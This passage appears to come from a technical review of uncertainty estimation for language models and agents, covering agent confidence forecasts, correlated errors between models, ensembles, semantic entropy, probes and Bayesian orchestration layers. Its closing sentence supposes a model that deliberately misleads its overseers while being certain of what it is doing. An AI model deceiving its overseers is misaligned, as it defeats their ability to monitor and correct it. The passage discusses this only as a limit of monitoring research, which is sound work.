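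The study therefore had agents state, at every step, the probability that the task would eventually succeed, and compared this with the outcome. The tasks were HotpotQA, where agents had up to six steps to look up articles and answer a question, and ALFWorld, a simulated household where they had up to 50 steps. The table gives stated confidence minus the success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

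| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents became more overconfident as the runs went on. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs that remain are increasingly likely to fail, and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough to match. The late figure for Gemini is imprecise because it is based on only 13 forecasts, but the other three agents show the same pattern.

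Combining all the steps into one calibration error hides much of this variation. The first agent's overall error was 0.125, which averages early underconfidence with late overconfidence. Recalibrating its forecasts with a single curve reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

The study also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. On ALFWorld, this baseline separated successful from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, while the agents' forecasts reached 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's figure is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually gave failing runs a higher chance of success than successful ones. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did, while the difference for Qwen was too small to be reliable.

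After recalibration, Llama's forecasts are also a real example of forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative. The study recalibrated them with a curve that could not reverse their order. Because that order was mostly wrong, the best such curve was almost flat and gave nearly every step the average success rate. The calibration error fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance level.

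A baseline that knows the final length of a run looks much stronger in such comparisons, but a monitor can't know that length while the run is in progress. All the steps of a run share one outcome, so they are not independent tests. The study resampled whole runs to estimate its margins of error and refitted the recalibration each time, which roughly doubled the margins for the fitted scores on HotpotQA.

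In ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agents' confidence in that action averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. Only 10% of those Qwen runs and 8% of those Llama runs eventually succeeded, mostly because undoing the damage used up the remaining steps. Even an accurate warning is therefore of little use if it comes only near the end of a run.

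The 50-step runs used models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, much weaker than the agents companies now deploy, so the errors may differ in size for deployed agents. All the agents' scores came from confidence that a single model stated in words, and the study did not test whether disagreement between several models would have given an earlier warning.

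## What disagreement between models fails to show

Disagreement between models can reveal an error only if the models make different errors. Models that share training data, an architecture or part of their training often make the same errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for developer and architecture.

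Part of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Faulty keys would account for a growing share of errors as models improve, which could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

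Such correlations limit the benefit of averaging. If N models have errors with mean zero, variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With ρ = 0.78, averaging three models lowers the error variance by 15%, and averaging more can't lower it by more than 22%. The variance between the models' forecasts is also at most 22% of the variance of one model's errors. Part of the other 78% is due to chance rather than shared ignorance. For example, two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because they make the same forecast about the same toss. Measuring shared ignorance therefore requires an estimate of how much of the error is due to chance.

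### Predictors outside the class

A posterior's class of predictors is misspecified if none of them matches the source. Disagreement between the predictors can then disappear while the error remains, as with the source outside the training mixture.

Suppose that every predictor in the class treats A and B as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, but the source strictly alternates between A and B. After 1,000 tokens, the posterior is concentrated around a bias of one half. The mutual information is about 0.0005 nats and the average entropy of the predictors is 0.693 nats, so the usual decomposition labels almost all the uncertainty aleatoric. None of it is aleatoric, because a predictor that used the previous token could be certain of the next one.

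Ensembles have the same limitation. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) points out that the members of an ensemble normally come from one class of models, so their disagreement leaves out the error of the class.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in a position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, that the problem remains even though large neural networks can in principle represent almost any function. Limited data and regularisation (techniques that favour simpler fits) can bias every copy of a network in the same direction, even when the network can represent the true function.

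In one experiment, an ensemble of ten networks was trained to predict a curve and the noise around it. In one region the curve was hard to learn and had almost no noise. The networks missed its shape there, but they disagreed little and predicted high noise. The noise estimate was too high because the variance such a network learns is roughly the true noise variance plus the squared error of its prediction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the learned variance is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The network then predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.51, about five times the true value.

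### The visible and invisible parts of a model's error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a language model's error its disagreement with similar models can reveal. They start from the log loss. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's prediction, then, averaged over contexts,

loss(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is the irreducible loss E, which remains even for a perfect model. The divergence is the reducible loss, which for a calibrated model measures all the epistemic uncertainty.

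Now combine several models into one predictor, called the pool. Adding and subtracting the pool's loss splits the average reducible loss of its members:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − pool loss) + (pool loss − E)

The first bracket is the spread, the amount by which pooling lowers the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part of epistemic uncertainty because it comes from differences between the members. The second bracket is the pool's remaining error, which they call invisible because comparing the members does not reveal it.

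Their main measure uses a geometric pool, which averages the members' log probabilities and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1:

ln q_pool(y) = average of ln q_s(y) − ln Z

The pool's loss on any token is therefore the average member loss plus ln Z, which makes the spread equal to −ln Z. It depends only on the predictions, so it is the same whichever token comes next.

Suppose one model gives A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The geometric pool gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. The table shows the losses, in nats, for two possible sources, both with an irreducible loss of zero.

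| | Source always gives A | Source always gives B |
|---|---|---|
| Average member loss | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Spread (visible) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Pool loss (invisible) | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Visible share of the error | 28% | 7% |

The models disagree by the same amount in both cases, but their remaining error is almost five times as large when the source always gives B.

### How the two parts change with model size

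Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied this split to several model families. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi are openly released and include several training runs at each size, with different random seeds. DataDecide also includes models trained on different datasets, C4 and Dolma. The researchers paired Qwen 2.5 models with Qwen 3 models of similar size, and also trained their own character-level models. They made 72 comparisons between public models, the largest of which paired two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models. They took the test text from an August 2026 web crawl to reduce overlap with the training data.

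Both parts of the error fell roughly in proportion to N^(−exponent), where N is the number of parameters. A larger exponent means a faster fall.

| Family | Parameters in the fit | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level | 0.86–170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (10–14%) |
| Pythia | 70–405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
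| DataDecide, C4 | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 0.5–15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.4–9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |

A tenfold increase in size reduced the invisible part by about 32% to 53%, compared with 17% to 37% for the visible part. Disagreement shrinks as models grow, but it accounts for a growing share of the remaining error. Disagreement's projected share at a trillion parameters is still well under half in every family.

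The exponents are less certain than they appear in the table. Pythia's visible exponent is 0.20 when the fit uses three sizes and 0.14 when it also includes two smaller ones. The projections extrapolate far beyond the models in the fits, and their ranges reflect only uncertainty about the irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss is the weakest point of the argument, because nobody knows how predictable text is. It can't exceed the lowest loss any model has achieved, which in these tests was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's 0.334 nats per byte. The best fit put it at 0.317, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The reported losses and spreads for Delphi give the following visible shares.

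| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Delphi, 447 million parameters | Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

Disagreement's share of the error hardly rises if the irreducible loss is at the bottom of its plausible range, and it falls if the irreducible loss is zero. For the public families, the trend reverses at an irreducible loss between 0.14 and 0.20. A value that low would mean text is much more predictable than the fits suggest. The spread does not depend on the estimate of irreducible loss, so the slow decline in disagreement is better supported than the growth in its share of the error.

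The disagreement also persisted with more context. It fell at first, then changed little as the context grew, up to 32,768 tokens for the Qwen pairs. It was higher on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs.

Disagreement captures only a small share of the error, but it can still show where the error is larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated each model's error in individual contexts by comparing its predictions with those of a stronger model. In the largest models tested from four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error between contexts, while one model's entropy explained 10% to 27%. For the character-level models, entropy was better at every size. The test may favour disagreement, because several of the stronger models came from the same family as the models being tested, and an error common to the whole family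 would not be counted.

### Models that share part of their training

One way to obtain several models with less compute is to train a single model for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their character-level models. If the copies separate at point b in a run of total length T, then compared with fully independent runs,

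share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

| Shared part of training | Spread lost | Compute saved for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Sharing the first tenth of training between models removes almost a third of their disagreement and saves only a twentieth of the compute. Early training therefore contributes to diversity far out of proportion to its length.

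The figure for 90% is an extrapolation, since no copies in the experiment separated later than 62.5% of the way through training. The formula also fails at the end of training, where it gives a loss of 86% for copies that are still identical, when the true loss is 100%. It may overstate the loss for larger models. On a separate text sample, pairs that shared 62.5% of training lost 75% of their spread at 2.7 million parameters and 62% at 170 million. Each size had only one parent model and one independent run for comparison.

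Adapters lose even more of the spread between models. The researchers froze the same late checkpoints and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. These pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of pairs in which all the weights continued training. Even when the adapters' rank was raised to half the model's width, their spread was less than half that of the pairs with all weights training. This supports the earlier concern that Bayesian adapters, which share all of pretraining, miss much of the base model's uncertainty.

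Rewarding the copies for disagreeing did not restore the lost information. In another experiment, one copy trained normally while the other received a reward for differing from it. With the strongest reward, the spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its usual value, but a rise in the two copies' average loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the increase.

In the smallest model tested, the spread rose by 12.9 thousandths of a bit per byte and the average member loss rose by 12.2, so the pool's loss fell by only about 0.7. A pair of independently trained models had a pool loss about 23 thousandths lower than that of the ordinary copies. The reward made the second copy different by making it worse, which increased the visible uncertainty without reducing the error the models shared.

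### Does disagreement collapse in larger models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives a reason why disagreement could disappear as models grow. Suppose each member of an ensemble is the average of many networks. As the number of networks in each member grows, the averages converge to the same prediction, so the members stop disagreeing even though the networks inside them still do. Two networks that have each learned the mixture of "always A" and "always B" agree for the same reason.

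Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work like an ensemble, averaging many different predictors internally. In his experiments on handwritten digits, the disagreement among ten networks, measured by mutual information, fell as they became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He then split a single wide network into ten overlapping parts and recovered much of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. This fits his explanation but doesn't establish it, because the procedure rewarded the parts for being different. Training can therefore create disagreement that is weak evidence of missing knowledge.

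Mutual information can also fall without becoming less useful for finding unfamiliar inputs. In the digit experiments, detection improved slightly as width increased, even though the scores shrank. When Kirsch put 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups, however, detection became slightly worse.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that the effect of model size on disagreement depends on how the models are sampled. With Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement fell slowly as vision transformers grew, but hardly changed across sizes of ResNet, an older type of image network. With a form of variational inference called IVON, disagreement rose with ResNet size. A trend measured with one approximation may therefore reflect the approximation as much as the models.

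The results on data also seem to conflict. Rosso and colleagues found that disagreement usually fell as a power of the number of training images, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it changed little once their character-level models had seen about 25 bytes of text per parameter. The image classifiers passed over small datasets hundreds of times, whereas the text models received new text as training continued. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-2 language model with Laplace-LoRA, the uncertainty also stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They attribute this to the much larger amount of pretraining data.

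All three studies measured disagreement, but only Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared it with an estimate of the total reducible loss. They argue that the trends in the other two studies describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, the part that appears as disagreement. Kirsch's collapse would then be compatible with a growing visible share, because disagreement can shrink while the rest of the error shrinks faster. But this doesn't seem to have happened in Kirsch's digit classifiers. Their disagreement kept falling after their accuracy had stopped improving, so the visible share probably fell too. The visible share may grow only while larger models still learn much more about the task, as larger language models do.

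### One larger model instead of an ensemble

If larger models disagree less because they make fewer errors, one larger model might replace an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on image classifiers by comparing an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had the same overall Brier score. The ensemble and the larger network improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

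Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement identifies unfamiliar images. Ensembles disagreed more on these images, but the individual networks were also less certain about them. Among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones, so in these tests it provided almost no information beyond a single network's uncertainty.

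That conclusion does not hold for every kind of unfamiliar input. In Malinin and Gales's translation experiments, disagreement detected much of the French text that the models confidently copied. Abe and colleagues mainly tested new photographs of the same kinds of object, for which the individual networks' confidence was a good guide. Disagreement seems most useful when unfamiliar inputs make each model more confident.

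An ensemble of S models predicts better than one model with S times as many parameters if the ensemble's spread exceeds the improvement from the extra size. Both quantities fall as models grow, but the spread falls more slowly in the language-model fits. If those fits hold for larger models, the ensemble will eventually predict better.

The size at which this happens is very uncertain. Comparing two Pythia models with one model that has twice as many parameters and the same training data, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that each of the two would need between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters. For DataDecide models, with training compute held equal, they estimate 20 to 750 billion parameters.

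At the sizes they measured, the larger single model usually had the lower loss on ordinary web text, which agrees with Abe and colleagues. One DataDecide pair, with 371 million parameters per model, beat a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. The pair only tied with a 598-million-parameter model trained on more data with almost the same training compute as the pair. On specialised text, where models disagree more, many ensembles had lower loss than the larger model. An ensemble may therefore be worth using for unusual inputs even when a larger model predicts ordinary text better.

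### Checking for shared error

Finding errors that all the models share requires information from outside the ensemble. The simplest source is a set of cases with known answers, drawn from the kind of work the system will do. The error rate among cases where all the models agree is the most informative measure, because these cases would look safe based on a disagreement score. The set needs to be fairly large, because even if 300 unanimous answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

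The same cases show which models are worth combining. For each pair, we can count how often both models are wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement links the two models.

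The correct answers should come from people or reliable records, because a language model judge can share the mistakes it is supposed to find. In the leaderboard data, judge models overrated less accurate models by marking shared errors as correct.

Retraining on different data can reveal some of the uncertainty that an ordinary ensemble misses. Jiménez and colleagues propose training models on separate datasets, with several random seeds for each, and comparing how much the models vary with the uncertainty estimate being tested. When new data are unavailable, separate parts of the existing dataset can approximate them. In their experiments, every method they evaluated gave a lower estimate than retraining did. Retraining still misses biases that all the runs share, so they recommend testing for bias separately and treating disagreement as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty.

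Another approach is to predict the error directly. *DEUP* (2021) trains a second model on the first model's errors on held-out data, then subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise from the predicted error. This can detect a mistake that every member of an ensemble makes, if similar mistakes appear in the held-out data. It also needs a good estimate of the noise, which for ordinary text is as hard to obtain as the irreducible loss.

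Johnson and colleagues avoid the need for a separate noise estimate by training a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question. Seeing one answer should not change the model's prediction for the other if the model has learned the distribution of answers, but otherwise it should, just as one toss changes the prediction for a coin of unknown bias. The size of this change measures what the model has not learned about the distribution, including anything that other copies of the model would also have failed to learn. The method requires calibrated predictions for pairs and training data with two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text rarely provides.

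## When signals from one model are enough

Several models take more compute to train and run than one, and their disagreement doesn't reveal errors they share. Many systems therefore score uncertainty with a single model. These scores are sometimes as good as a posterior at detecting wrong answers, but what they mean depends on the kind of question.

### What each signal measures

The simplest scores use the probabilities the model computed while writing its answer. *LProp* (2026) describes two, the average entropy of the next-token distributions and the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. The first is high when many continuations were plausible at each step, and the second is high when the answer's wording was improbable. Neither requires the model to generate extra text, but both can be high when only the wording is uncertain.

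Semantic entropy avoids most of this problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning. If 15 of 20 answers have one meaning and 5 have another, the semantic entropy is 0.562 nats. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses 20 extra answers per question, and generating them takes most of the computation. Even so, an answer with a 5% probability will be missing from all 20 samples 36% of the time. Long texts need even more samples. One method in *SeSE* (2025) splits a text into claims, asks several questions about each claim and averages the semantic entropy of the answers.

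The model can also state how confident it is. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant that shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, better prompts do not reliably fix overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

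A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's hidden states (its internal activations) as input. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy, so the system doesn't need to sample answers when it is in use. *LProp* instead trains on whether past answers were wrong. A probe for semantic entropy will give a low score to a mistake that the model makes consistently, but a probe trained on errors can learn to detect such mistakes if the labelled examples include them.

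Iterative prompting adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt and repeats the question. Suppose a model gives "1911" a probability of 0.2 as the answer to a history question. If the probability rises to 0.7 once the prompt mentions 1911 as an earlier answer, the model is using its own guess as evidence, which suggests that it has not learned the year. The method uses the same idea as training a model on pairs of answers, but requires no training. Its weakness is that language models also tend to copy text from the prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the reported gains from iterative prompting come mainly from questions with several correct answers.

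Input clarification looks for uncertainty in the question. One generates several more specific versions of the question, has the model answer each, and applies the usual entropy decomposition with clarified questions in place of predictors:

total = disagreement between versions + average entropy within each version

The roles are reversed here. Disagreement between versions comes from the question, so it counts as aleatoric, and the entropy that remains within each version counts as epistemic.

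*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that the answers also depend on the model's knowledge. If a model has no information about either meaning of a question, it may give the same guess for both, and the question will look unambiguous. The paper therefore estimates ambiguity from the interpretations alone, which also avoids generating answers that the system may never use.

### One ambiguous question and one obscure one

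"Who won the championship in 2024?" is ambiguous because it does not name the sport. A model might name England's football champions in half its samples and baseball's World Series winners in the other half. If asked for the third mayor of a small town, the same model might split its guesses evenly between two names.

| | Championship | Mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
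| Disagreement between clarified versions (nats) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Average entropy within each version (nats) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Useful response | Ask which sport | Look up the name |

Semantic entropy is the same for both questions because it depends only on how the answers vary.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each of its 539 questions had three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several correct answers and one with essential context removed. When context was missing, the models almost never asked for it. They usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

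When a question has several correct answers, the negative log probability of an answer can suggest a gap in knowledge even though the answer is right. For example, if a model spreads its probability evenly over eight equally good answers, each has a probability of 1/8 and a negative log probability of 2.08 nats.

The table shows rejection ratios (1 is perfect, 0 is random), averaged over the five models.

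| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic entropy scored at most 0.012 higher than the probability of a single answer, so the extra samples added very little. The score for stated confidence varied most between models. On questions with one correct answer, it was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. None of the five models reasons at length before answering, so the results may not carry over to current reasoning models.

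### Comparisons with ensembles and posteriors

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why scores that take little compute do well on trivia. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the divergence KL(p* ‖ p) from the true distribution of answers p* to the model's distribution p. If only one answer is correct, this equals −ln p(correct answer). High entropy means that no answer, including the correct one, has a high probability, so the divergence must be large. Low entropy usually means a small divergence if the model is accurate on average, although confident mistakes remain possible.

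When a question can have several correct answers, this link disappears. For any prediction p over K answers, the true distribution could equal p, which makes the error zero. It could also put all its probability on the answer to which p assigns the lowest probability, which makes the error at least ln K. No score calculated from p alone can distinguish the two cases.

Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. If each member is certain of a different answer and the true answers are evenly spread, mutual information is at its maximum even though the average prediction is exactly right. This holds for a single answer, but the average would still be wrong about several answers taken together, just as the mixture of "always A" and "always B" is wrong about repeated flips of a fair coin. The high mutual information therefore does reflect missing knowledge, which a test on single answers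 can't detect.

The experiments measured how often a score ranked two questions in the same order as the true error, where guessing would give 0.5. With pretrained models on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.91 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.87 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the mutual information of an ensemble of all three scored 0.85. After instruction tuning, the ensemble scored 0.87, higher than semantic entropy did for any single model (0.73 to 0.84). This fits the earlier finding that post-training damages calibration.

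The ensemble's result is the same whichever model it is compared with, so Tomov and colleagues probably measured it against the ensemble's own error. The comparison is therefore only approximate.

On 468 questions with several correct answers, semantic entropy scored 0.52 to 0.59 and the ensemble scored 0.50 to 0.51. Linear probes did slightly better, at 0.57 to 0.65. Iterative prompting, a method designed for such questions, scored within 0.05 of semantic entropy.

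These results look worse than those of Goloburda and colleagues partly because the target is harder. Tomov and colleagues estimated p* from how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, but its divergence from the estimated p* is infinite. Near-chance performance therefore means that the scores don't detect when a model's answer frequencies differ from p*. They may still detect wrong answers, which is what most users need.

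*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) includes posteriors over weights in its comparison. The table gives AUROCs for Google's Gemma 2 9B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and TriviaQA, which can be used with or without a passage. The last two columns show how well each score detected when the researchers had replaced the passage with a wrong one.

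| Score | Own errors: CoQA | Own errors: TriviaQA, no passage | Wrong passage: CoQA | Wrong passage: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.568 |
| Semantic entropy, 16 samples | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.675 |
| Laplace-LoRA, independent weights | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.828 | 0.688 |
| Five adapters, entropy of the average | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.830 | 0.683 |
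| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| Five adapters, lowest probability | 0.844 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.882 |

The last row uses the smallest probability that any adapter gives the chosen answer, which is the score that Manchingal and colleagues propose.

The entropy of one token was better at finding the model's own errors than either semantic entropy or the ensemble's mutual information. Mutual information did much better at detecting a wrong passage. Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern in translation.

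The advantage of the posterior methods may be smaller than it looks, because both single-model scores came from Gemma without any adapter, while the other methods used adapters trained for the task. The comparison doesn't include the entropy of a single trained adapter, which would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning alone.

None of these scores detects harmful requests. Gemma's average entropy was 0.02 on harmful prompts and 0.69 on harmless ones, because safety training makes a refusal almost certain. The adapters also agreed more on the harmful prompts.

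Confident mistakes are the clearest case for using more than one model. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current scores measure self-consistency and therefore miss false answers that a model gives consistently. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers had significantly more disagreement with other developers' models than right ones did.

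### Small draft models as a stand-in for the posterior

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, try to reduce the computation needed for a posterior-based score. They use draft models, small models that some systems already run to speed up a large one. A draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model, called the target, checks them in a single pass.

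Let q₁ to q_K be the drafts' next-token distributions, q_mix their average, and p_T the average prediction over the target's posterior. The score is the drafts' average divergence from p_T, and it splits exactly into two parts:

average of KL(q_k ‖ p_T) = average of KL(q_k ‖ q_mix) + KL(q_mix ‖ p_T)

Park and colleagues call the first part variance, because it measures disagreement between the drafts, and the second bias, because it measures how far the drafts as a group are from the target. Suppose one draft gives a token a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and the target's average is 0.8. The variance is 0.102 nats, the bias is 0.028, and the score is 0.130.

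The formula does not show how far the score is from the target's true mutual information. The score's accuracy depends on the assumption that the drafts vary in the same way as samples from the target's posterior. If every sample of the target gave the same prediction, the true mutual information would be zero, but drafts that imitated the target imperfectly would still produce a positive score.

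In the main experiment, the target was Llama 3.1 8B and the drafts were six copies of Llama 3.2 3B. The target wrote four solutions to each GSM8K problem. Each draft trained on a separate part of this data, because drafts trained on the same data became too similar, even with random differences in their starting weights. To approximate p_T, Park and colleagues trained another model to imitate the target while adding fresh random noise to the target's weights at each step. The best imitation of many noisy copies is their average, so one pass through this model replaces several passes through the target.

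| | Error in estimated uncertainty | Rank correlation | AUROC for wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B drafts | 0.327 | 0.878 | 0.785 |
| Trained 3B drafts | 0.204 | 0.917 | 0.784 |
| Trained 1B drafts | 0.444 | 0.895 | 0.778 |
| TokUR, three noisy copies of the 8B target | – | – | 0.782 |

Training the 3B drafts reduced the estimation error by 38%, but it did not help detect wrong solutions. The reference for "true" uncertainty came from only three noisy copies of the target, so the experiment shows that small models can reproduce the effect of this noise, but not that the noise represents a posterior. Earlier results from TokUR give reason to doubt that it does, since TokUR's epistemic score detected errors barely better than its aleatoric score. Park and colleagues did not compare their score with the target's ordinary token entropy, which needs no drafts.

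The savings in computation are also uncertain. TokUR's three passes through the 8-billion-parameter target use 24 billion parameters per token. Six 3B drafts and one pass through the target use 26 billion, or 1.08 times as many. Park and colleagues also give a figure of 0.75, which matches the six drafts without the target's pass. With 1B drafts, the total is 14 billion, or 0.58 times TokUR's. Park and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible when a system already runs drafts, but a system that normally runs one draft would have to run five more.

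### Uncertainty about the weights or about the task

Supporters of weight posteriors argue that one distribution can't show why a model is confident. Manchingal and colleagues point out that a sharp prediction may reflect strong evidence, or fine-tuning may have settled on one of several answers that fit the data. Lin and colleagues report that a posterior over adapters had 84% lower calibration error than a point estimate on Winogrande-small, and they attribute their gains to probabilistic training rather than to rescaling afterwards. These points, along with the argument that sampling now takes a manageable amount of compute, make a reasonable case for posteriors in small fine-tuning tasks.

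Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* for keeping the probabilities outside the language model. They consider full posteriors over weights infeasible for realistic systems and cite evidence that language models do not reliably update like Bayesian learners. Their main objection would remain even with unlimited computation. When a system must find the cause of an outage, its next-token distribution can be sharp while it is still unclear whether the cause was a memory leak, a timing bug or a change in another company's software.

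Their alternative is a separate program that stores a probability for each possible outcome of the task and updates it after every message from a model or tool:

new belief ∝ old belief × [q(outcome | message) / prior(outcome)]^α

Here q is the probability of the outcome given the message, which developers estimate from past tasks with known results. The exponent α reduces the effect of unreliable or repetitive sources. Suppose a piece of code has a 50% chance of passing its tests, and two reviewers each report results that normally mean an 80% chance. If both reports count fully, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second reviewer uses the same language model as the first, an α of 0.5 would reduce the second report's factor from 4 to 2, and the odds would be 8 to 1, or 89%.

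Supporters of weight posteriors can reply that this program depends on the quality of the evidence it receives. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that treating agents' messages as independent produces overconfidence when the agents share a model or a source of documents, and that q may be wrong when the tasks change. They recommend smaller values of α, regular recalibration and handing difficult cases to a person. But a signal from the weights could help most with new kinds of tasks, because past outcomes provide little information about them.

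Papamarkou and colleagues answer that even a fully Bayesian language model would need a separate layer to weigh the costs of actions against beliefs about the task. Their argument is convincing, and the two approaches are compatible because disagreement between adapters could be one of the messages that layer receives. But the case for the layer is still theoretical. They present designs without experiments, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse because it lacks explicit probabilities.

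Some researchers who have worked on Bayesian deep learning have also become less optimistic about its value for AI safety. Bayesian methods tend to lag years behind the best models, and the approximations that need less compute have their own problems. Advanced systems may also combine many components, and making each one Bayesian would not guarantee that the whole behaves sensibly, which is another reason to keep beliefs about the task in an outer layer. The most serious objection for safety is that uncertainty estimates do not address deception, because a model that deliberately misleads its overseers may be quite certain about what it is doing.

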